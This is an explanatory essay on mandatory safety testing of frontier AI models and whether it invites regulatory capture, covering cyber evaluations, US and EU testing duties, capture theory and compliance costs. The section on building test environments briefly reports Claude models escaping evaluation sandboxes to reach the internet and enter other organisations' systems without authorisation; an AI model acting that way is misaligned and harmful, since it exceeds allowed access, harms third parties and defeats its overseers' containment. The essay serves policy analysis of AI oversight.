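# Mandatory Safety Testing of Frontier AI and the Risk of Regulatory Capture

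## What safety testing of frontier AI involves and what the law requires now

Safety testing of frontier AI means examining frontier models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, usually before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that can write, program and reason across many subjects and is among the most capable of its time. Few companies can afford to train one, and those that do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, by their capability or by both, and some add a revenue test to single out the large developers.

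Governments began to take the safety of frontier AI seriously in 2023, when OpenAI was publicly advocating licences for powerful models and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Support for regulation then weakened, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American, European and industry rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. President Trump's administration set out to remove rules on AI developers and opposed state AI laws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could independently find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. The White House then considered, for the first time under Trump, a government review of the most capable models before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme.

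### One test, from the question to the decision

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's safeguards, or of capabilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm. For example, an evaluation may test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Success is easy to verify in this case because testers can check whether the model got into the target computer.

The evaluators start with a broad concern, such as whether a model is dangerous to computer networks, and narrow it to a question they can measure, such as whether the model can take over a simulated company network with ordinary hacking tools and no human help. They then build the targets. A simple target is a single program with one planted flaw and a hidden string of text that only a successful intruder can read. A harder one is a small network, where the model has to enter through one machine, steal passwords and move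 on to the next machine. The evaluators connect the model to a command line inside an isolated environment, fix the number of attempts and the computing budget, and record every command.

Isolating a model during testing is difficult. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

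Evaluators usually want to test a model both with its safeguards off, to measure what it can do, and with them on, to measure whether an attacker could use those abilities through the product on sale. The difference matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, so a user can remove the safeguards and keep the abilities.

The scores mean little without a comparison. Suppose a model completes six of ten intrusions. That is unremarkable if a free scanning tool completes five, but alarming if last year's best model completed none. When the concern is a human attacker using the model as an assistant, the relevant measure is uplift, the success rate of people with the model minus that of similar people without it. In a hypothetical test where novices succeed at 30% of the tasks with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.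 Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking comments on draft guidance for such evaluations until 22 February 2027.

A high score shows that the model has the ability being tested, once evaluators have ruled out cheating, such as looking up a published solution. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have raised the score.

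The last step is deciding which scores call for which response, and then choosing between releasing the model as planned, adding safeguards, limiting it to selected users and withholding it. The developer usually makes both decisions, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos. Much of the argument over mandatory testing is about who should set the thresholds instead, and who should act when a model crosses one.

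### Four duties that go by the name of testing

A politician who calls for mandatory testing may mean any of four legal duties, which require very different things of a company.

The lightest requirement is to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe harms the developer looks for, how it assesses and reduces the risk of them, and how it protects the model from theft. CSIS found this requirement in all nine of the laws, bills, codes and industry proposals it compared, generally with permission to redact commercial secrets. A duty to publish does not by itself stop a company from describing easy tests.

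The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty to test the model itself. Developers of the most capable class of models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The company's own staff may carry out the evaluation. The American state laws require a risk assessment, which leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

Legislators have found it much harder to pass a requirement that developers let outsiders test their models. New York's RAISE Act contained such a requirement until fierce opposition led to its removal. California legislators added one to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Both laws leave outside evaluation optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois kept the requirement in its bill, S.B. 315.

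Europe has had the same dispute. The AI Act allows developers to evaluate their own models. But signatories to its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out how they will meet the Act's broad duties, commit to using outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Industry objected that even with these exceptions, the commitment went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

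A duty to pass a test before release differs in kind from the other duties because it takes the final decision away from the developer, so the test works as a licence. When an outside evaluator has no veto, the company can release a model even after the evaluator reports that it did badly.

The table shows the position as of December 2026. "Voluntary" covers both company promises and schemes that no law requires companies to join.

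| Jurisdiction | Publish a safety framework | Test | Let an outsider test | Pass a test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Voluntary (Code of Practice) | In force | Voluntary (Code of Practice) | No duty |
| California | In force | In force, as a risk assessment | Voluntary | No duty |
| New York | Enacted, due in force January 2027 | Enacted, as a risk assessment | Voluntary | No duty |
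| Illinois | Approved | Approved, as a risk assessment | Approved | No duty |
| US federal | Voluntary | Voluntary; duty proposed | Voluntary; duty proposed | Proposed |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No duty |

Some of these entries need qualification. California's law took effect in January 2026, although CSIS gives January 2027. The Illinois row is marked "approved" because CSIS's analysis, which runs to June 2026, recorded the bill's approval, but its duties may not bind anyone yet. Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them by agreement with the developers, and the promise to publish frameworks comes from the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in May 2024. The same term can also cover more firms in the European Union than in the American states, because the EU's threshold for training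 computation is lower.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The federal scheme in the table is voluntary on paper but less clearly so in practice. It is based on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmarking process to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model falls in that category, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help select the "trusted partners" who will receive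 it early.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. News reports have tended to describe the period more broadly, as a review before release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order therefore lets the government examine one kind of capability but attaches no consequence to what it finds.

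An earlier draft allowed longer access, up to 90 days, which some industry officials had pushed to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The timing suggests that the calls may have led to the shorter period, but doesn't prove it.

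Officials finished the framework by early August and showed it to the companies at a closed meeting. It exempts open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework to the public. Because the capability threshold is classified, nobody outside the government and the participating firms can check where it is set or whom it benefits.

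The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does some of the testing. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the unit's new name. The unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have such agreements. The administration plans to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

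The companies may not be entirely free to decline. In mid-June the government issued an export control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually. 高 (2026) describes both episodes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese-language account of the August meeting. The article also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who believes a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that the White House has maintained it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's eventual decision to release. Such pressure can work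 much like a requirement to pass a test, but without a published standard or a defined way to appeal.

The companies have since promised more in a White House accord, signed on 29 September by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI. The accord sets out four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirement.

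Members of Congress have proposed binding federal duties, but none has become law. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Hawley said it would make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act are pending in the House. The Great American AI Act would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Lawyers use the term preemption when federal law displaces state law in this way.

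Only a draft bill under negotiation in the Senate comes close to requiring models to pass safety tests. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. It too would override state AI laws. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting; the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027.

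### The problem

Whichever duty a legislature chooses, the firms it wants to test hold most of the expertise, the models and the money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. In mid-2026 CAISI had $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, another think tank, thought CAISI needed $84 million a year. Evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them in. Largely the same companies also advise regulators everywhere, as CSIS observes of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that wants a competent rule can hardly avoid consulting these companies, but they may in effect write the rule and choose tests that their models already pass. Officials who depend on the companies for knowledge and access may write the rule to suit the companies.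 Or the rule may make demands that a large developer can afford to meet and a smaller or open-weight rival cannot. Because weak and strict rules can both serve the leading firms, the strictness of a testing law is a poor guide to whose interest it serves.

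## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards a special interest, such as that of the regulated industry. Many people use the term more loosely. The legal scholar Reiss (2014), for instance, describes capture as an extremely close relationship between regulators and industry. That description would fit almost any government body that tests frontier models, because such a body needs the developers' cooperation to work. The looser meaning therefore cannot be used to distinguish a testing programme that protects the public from one that protects the developers.

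### Stigler's theory and its amendments

The modern theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to correct markets that serve the public badly. Almost every serious discussion of capture since then has cited the article, although it does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

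Stigler treated regulation as a product that is bought and sold. Governments can force people to pay taxes and obey rules, which no company can do. An industry may want a government to use that power to give it money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products or fix prices. Stigler thought firms usually prefer protection from rivals to money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted one new major carrier between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote.

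The sellers are politicians, who need votes and campaign resources. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a textbook chapter, shows why a few firms can outbid the public. In its example, a pollution rule would cost ten companies $8 million each and bring 340 million Americans an average benefit of $10. The public would gain about $3.4 billion and the companies would lose $80 million, but the companies would probably lobby much harder because few people would study a rule to gain $10.

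Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. Stigler found that limits were stricter in states where the average rail haul was shorter, and took this as evidence of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, that long rail hauls may be typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A government that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits.

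Sam Peltzman, another economist, amended the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's model, the regulator wants political support from consumers as well as industry, so it gives neither side everything it asks for. His model fits the record better than Stigler's stronger claim, since industries often fight costly rules and lose. Peltzman has more recently pointed out that useful rules can also hurt small firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can.

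Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the theory and evidence with an emphasis on utilities, covers the trade in votes and money that Stigler described, as well as other kinds of influence such as jobs for former officials, selective information and coercive pressure. Dal Bó called empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Eight years later, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter still thought that judgement broadly correct.

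### A definition with a standard of proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a stricter definition. Under this definition, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to the advantage of the industry it governs, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The definition covers both the text of a law and its application. Although it names industry, Carpenter and Moss accept that other groups, such as labour unions, can capture regulation too.

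Unlike most everyday accusations of capture, this definition requires intent. An industry may benefit from a rule by luck, through an official's mistake, or because a good rule happens to suit it. Stigler had proposed inferring a law's purpose from who gains by it, but every regulation makes somebody better off, so an investigator who looks for a winner will always find one. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases of capture, but they consider false accusations the more common error.

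Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong when the public would be better off if the government repealed the regulation or replaced it entirely. They express this as a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth keeping while B − K − C stays above η, the smallest net benefit that justifies regulating at all. Suppose B is 100, K is 40 and η is zero. Capture is weak if C is 30, because the regulation still has a net benefit of 30, but strong if C is 70, because the regulation then leaves the public worse off by 10.

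Repealing a testing law makes sense only if capture is strong, but critics often call for repeal on evidence of industry influence alone. A law that large developers have shaped somewhat in their favour may still catch dangerous models, in which case the sensible response is to repair it.

### Two directions

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep new firms out. Such a rule can ban them openly, set a standard that incumbents already meet, or exempt products already on sale. Dickinson (2026) applies the same concern to technology in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

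Capture can also weaken a rule or leave it unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An agency may inspect less often than the law intended, or interpret a duty so narrowly that it costs the industry little. Federal preemption of state laws can have the same effect. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that certain state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Preemption alone does not prove capture, since a single national rule can serve the public better than fifty different ones.

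Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to weaken rules is probably now much more common than pressure to extend them. One reason is that every firm in an industry benefits from lower costs, so firms can easily campaign for them together, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner went further and argued that the word "capture" was no longer useful, because firms today mostly try to weaken regulation and seldom try to take control of it to use against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree that this shift has happened but still use the word for both kinds of influence.

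The broader usage is more helpful for frontier AI because the same testing law could require paperwork that is too costly for small firms and set a pass mark that is too low to constrain large ones. Making the law stricter could fix the pass mark but make the paperwork even more costly.

### What capture is not

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, whereas capture is a result. A developer is lobbying when it tells a legislator that a proposed test is technically impossible, and it may be right. Lobbying is evidence of capture only if it moves the rule away from the public interest.

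Rent-seeking means pursuing income through political favour instead of by making something customers want. Kiesling, in *What is Regulatory Capture?*, quotes a description of the theories of rent-seeking and regulatory capture as closely related, and they do overlap. But a company can seek rents without influencing a regulator, for example by lobbying for a tariff or a cash grant.

A firm can gain by making its competitors' operations more expensive, even if its own costs rise as well, because competitors with higher costs tend to sell less and charge more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that it can pay off in the short run without driving the rival out of business. A firm can raise its rivals' costs through regulation, or without help from government, for instance by negotiating high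 wages for the key staff that the whole industry employs.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the legal shops were closed. The bootleggers' profit does not make the rule bad or the Baptists insincere. Wansley (2019) even recommends such alliances in *Virtuous Capture*, arguing that where powerful firms block a justified regulation, the best strategy may be to strengthen other groups that would profit from it in the long run. Companies that sell safety evaluations could be such a group for AI testing, although they would also gain from unnecessary tests.

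### How capture happens without corruption

A regulator can become dependent on an industry simply because the industry knows more, so capture rarely requires bribery. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of this as "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as regulated companies gaining control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the material they submit. An agency has to work through that material, and groups with small budgets cannot answer it all. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone have this effect in American AI policy, but a developer can also influence officials in meetings or by deciding what testers may see.

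A regulator can depend on an industry's knowledge without being captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on regulators of very complex industries. Because such a regulator needs information that only the companies have, it may make decisions that look favourable to industry while honestly pursuing the public interest. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

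A regulator may also come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. In an interview with the economics publication ProMarket, he described an industry swaying regulators through non-material influences such as prestige. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined, as it aged, to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party.

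Cultural capture fits Carpenter and Moss's definition awkwardly. Kwak regards it as more an outcome than a strategy, but they count it only if firms set out to shape the regulator's thinking for private gain. Their definition would therefore include officials whom a developer set out to persuade but exclude those who adopt the developer's view of risk after years of working with its engineers, even though the second group may do as much damage.

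The most visible channel for capture is the movement of staff between regulator and industry. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior post at Comcast, a cable company the commission regulated, a little over a year after casting a pivotal vote in a series of decisions friendly to the industry. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible in such a case but unproven. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on a future employer, or may enforce the rules skilfully to look worth hiring. People who come from industry bring its assumptions, but also knowledge that the agency may have no other way to get.

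Companies can capture a regulator through threats as well as through friendly relations. Carpenter and Moss include models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives way because a company threatens political or legal retaliation. Such a threat is hard to detect if the regulator never proposes the rule that would provoke retaliation.

### A test in three questions

Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof to a testing rule means asking what the public interest required, what the rule does instead, and who caused the difference.

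An answer to the opening question has to be specific enough to dispute. "Safe AI" is too vague. A usable answer would be that, before release, someone other than the developer should examine any model that could break into hospital networks. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works best where a legislature has set a clear duty and an agency carries it out, as with the duty to evaluate models under the EU's AI Act. It is less useful for American federal testing, where Congress has enacted no such duty, and it cannot reveal capture of the legislature itself.

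The next step is to compare the rule, and how officials enforce it, with that requirement. The result is often weaker evidence of capture than it seems. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that there is no accepted standard for how much bias amounts to capture, or for whether a single weakened rule is enough. It also warns against treating every disaster in a regulated industry as evidence of capture, since regulation can fail for many other reasons.

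Causation is usually the hardest part of capture to prove. The evidence must show that the industry tried to change the rule, and that its efforts were strong enough to explain much of the change. Useful evidence includes successive drafts, dated meetings, company memos and wording that passed from a firm's proposal into the law. Evidence of a motive is not enough on its own. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision, to keep costs down and reception good.

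The executive order of June 2026 leaves a similar gap. Some industry officials pushed for a shorter period of government access to new models, and the final text shortened it. But this does not show how long the testers need, and if they can do the work in 30 days, the public has lost nothing from the change.

Such a high standard of proof is appropriate for accusing a particular company or agency. Legislators designing a new testing system can act on much weaker evidence, just as a bank has different people approve and record payments without first proving that anyone is a thief.

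### Three hard cases

A large developer that supports a testing law isn't necessarily acting in the public interest, even if the law would cost it more than its rivals. The cost may still be a smaller share of its revenue. If a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion spends $20 million a year to comply, it spends 0.2% of its revenue. An entrant that spends $2 million out of $20 million spends 10%, fifty times the developer's share. Even if the law took a larger share of the developer's revenue than of its rivals', the developer might still gain by heading off a stricter bill. Its executives might also believe that the law is necessary.

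If the public interest required this law, there has been no capture, even if compliance is costly and the developer expects to profit from its rivals' difficulties. The case for capture is much stronger if a cheaper test would have protected the public equally well and the developer worked to defeat it. An investigator would therefore learn more by examining the alternatives the developer opposed than by examining the law it endorsed.

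In the second case, a government agency lacks specialists, so it borrows engineers from a developer to write a test of hacking ability. The arrangement combines dependence on industry knowledge, a shared outlook and movement of staff, but it might also produce the best test available. The engineers could unintentionally favour their employer by choosing tasks they had already used inside the company, in which case the developer's next model would have safeguards tuned to those tasks.

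The agency can check for this by asking evaluators independent of the developer to write a second set of tasks for the same danger. If the developer's models look safe on the original tasks and dangerous on the new ones, while other companies' models score about the same on both, the original test probably favours the developer. Even then, the case would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture without evidence of intent, such as instructions from the company to leave certain attacks out. The agency should correct the test whether or not it finds such evidence. If the flawed test still catches some dangerous models that nobody would otherwise have examined, any capture is weak, and abolishing the test would make the public less safe.

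The last case concerns investors who persuade a legislature to exempt start-ups from testing, including start-ups they own. Stigler noticed that politics can favour small firms, although people often imagine that only the largest engage in capture. When the American government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest 3.8%. In the start-up case, the investors' action and their financial motive may both be on the public record, so the third question is easier to answer than usual.

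Whether the exemption amounts to capture then depends on which companies it covers. If it spares only companies whose models are too weak to cause serious harm, it may be what the public interest requires, even though the investors profit from it. If it also spares a start-up whose model can do as much damage as a tested one, the public loses protection for reasons unrelated to danger. The investors could reply that more competition also benefits the public and is worth some additional risk. That is a legitimate argument, but they would have to show that the gain from competition outweighs the danger from the untested models, and that a cheaper test could not have secured both competition and safety.

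## Whether mandatory testing protects large developers from competition

A law that requires safety tests could shield established developers from competition even if none of them asked for it. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. Most of the cost of testing is fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
2. That cost is heavy for an entrant.
3. The law covers entrants, or discourages firms from growing large enough for the law to cover them.
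4. Entrants gain nothing from testing that makes up for the cost.

The argument works only if all four hold. How well they hold depends on the law and on the kind of entrant, because a start-up that trains a frontier model has very different finances from one that builds products on another developer's model.

### Is the cost fixed?

Evaluators have to build the same simulated network and write the same tasks however many customers a model has, so the cost of testing should vary little with the developer's size. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), the most detailed estimate for frontier models, assumes roughly that. It priced the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which were stricter than those in other versions then under negotiation. Compliance would cost about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual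 measure of training computation) and about €1.41 million for one trained with 10^26. The larger model requires 33 times the investment but costs only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance.

One objection is that more capable models need harder tests. The Future Society allowed for this by assuming that a developer's own evaluations take a third longer with each tenfold increase in computation, but that figure is a guess and may be too low. Large developers also release more models and have to test each one. But they can reuse their staff and test environments, so their tenth evaluation should cost less than a new entrant's first.

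Another objection is that AI will do much of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that legislators could pass rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. This would ease the concern that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups. Automation should help most with reports and record-keeping. It would do less to reduce an outside evaluator's fee or shorten a compulsory wait before release, so the cost of compliance would probably be smaller but still largely fixed.

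### A worked example

Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year for testing and delays one release a year by 30 days. The smallest of three developers has a single product, so all its sales depend on the new model. The two larger developers keep selling their older models during the delay, and the new model accounts for a fifth of each one's sales. Each developer's lost sales equal its yearly revenue times the share that depends on the new model times 30/365.

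| Yearly revenue | Testing cost | Testing cost as share of revenue | Sales lost in 30 days | Lost sales as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% | $1.6 million | 8.2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% | $8.2 million | 1.6% |
| $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% | $164 million | 1.6% |

Testing costs the smallest developer three times as much as the sales it loses during the wait. For the other two, the wait costs more than the tests, and for the largest it costs 33 times as much. A large developer therefore has good reason to accept the tests and fight over the timetable, which is consistent with the push by some industry officials to shorten the government's early access.

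The burden also looks less unequal when sales lost during the wait are counted. The cost of testing alone, as a share of revenue, is 500 times larger for the smallest developer than for the largest. With lost sales included, the total is 33% of revenue for the smallest and 1.7% for the largest, which is about 20 times larger.

Lost sales overstate the harm because a developer that sells less also spends less on running its model, and some customers will just buy a month later. Testing can also overlap with other preparations for launch. But incumbents keep selling their older models during the wait, and a customer the entrant would have won may sign a long contract with one of them. The entrant's loss could then last well beyond 30 days.

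### The estimates and the price of a frontier model

Revenue is a misleading basis for comparison for an entrant that trains a frontier model, because the firm relies on investors' money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports estimates that each frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continues, single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The $5 million in the example is 1% of a $500 million programme and 0.5% of a $1 billion one.

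Most published estimates of the cost of compliance are below $5 million. The Future Society estimated it at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, pay an outside evaluator, and spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management. It drew partly on interviews at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and on compliance costs in industries such as medical devices. The Future Society called the estimate preliminary and used it to argue for stricter rules. However, the staffing assumption has little effect on the conclusion that compliance costs are a small share of investment. A team ten times as large working for twice as long would cost about €7.3 million, or 1.5% of a €500 million programme.

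The estimate for New York's RAISE Act is much rougher. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, a rate for cybersecurity consultants that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, the highest first-year estimate is about $416,000. The method is weak because language models have no records of compliance costs. Rinehart, who opposes the bill, took the wide range as a sign that the bill's costs were unpredictable.

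The bill Rinehart used also required regular third-party audits, which legislators later removed. The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's S.B. 53. At least for the audit work, Rinehart's figures are therefore more likely too high than too low for either law as it now stands.

A federal rule proposed under President Biden would have required quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters. The government estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among the 15 companies the rule might have covered and gets 333 hours each. Industry groups called the total far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. Official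 estimates of this kind have a poor record. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two other estimates that often come up in the debate over the EU's AI Act, that compliance could cost up to €400,000 and that it could add up to 17% to development costs. On a €500 million model, 17% would be €85 million, about sixty times The Future Society's highest estimate. The percentage makes more sense for products that the Act calls high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, which may cost only a few million euros to build. According to The Future Society, the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for one such product would cost roughly €330,000.

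Smaller firms that build such products have a stronger complaint. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article about differing state rules, cites Harvard Kennedy School research in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. That drop implies the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance before the costs tripled. No estimate of the cost of frontier testing comes near that share of a frontier developer's budget.

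None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting, and all of them compare the burden with spending at today's frontier. Testing is a heavier burden, relative to spending, for a developer that reaches the same capability later and more cheaply. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. If a follower can match last year's best model for $20 million, a $5 million test adds a quarter to its costs. The Future Society's figures show a similar pattern, with the burden as a share of investment about 19 times heavier at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. The premise that testing burdens entrants heavily is therefore weak for firms at the frontier and much stronger for those catching up, if the law covers them.

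### Does the law cover entrants?

In the United States, mandatory testing mostly does not protect large developers from competition. California's S.B. 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but some other duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York first covered developers based on their spending on computation, then switched to a $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under the California law, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The $20 million developer in the example would avoid most of the cost. The EU has a lower threshold for training computation, so its rules can cover more firms.

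Defenders of the argument reply that an exemption shifts the problem to developers just below the line, who have a reason to stay there. If crossing the line costs $5 million a year and a developer earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in extra sales to recover the cost. It is therefore worse off with revenue between $500 million and $525 million than just under $500 million. A developer growing by 10% a year would take six months to pass through that range, and one doubling its sales would take less than three weeks. Few investors would tell a fast-growing company to stop growing to avoid that temporary loss. A heavier requirement, such as a licence that the government could refuse, would discourage growth more.

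Evidence from the wider economy suggests that compliance burdens mid-sized firms most. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024) measured how much of their wage bills American firms spend on complying with regulation. They identified the tasks in each occupation that regulation requires and combined these with government survey data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on these tasks, depending on how broadly the researchers defined them.

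The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms near the peak spent a share 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest. These figures imply that the largest firms spent a share about 25% greater than the smallest, the opposite of what a simple fixed-cost argument predicts. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the curve to many rules exempting small firms and to large firms saving money by giving the work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement explain it. Trebbi and Zhang report the same curve in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, the version in *The Review of Financial Studies*.

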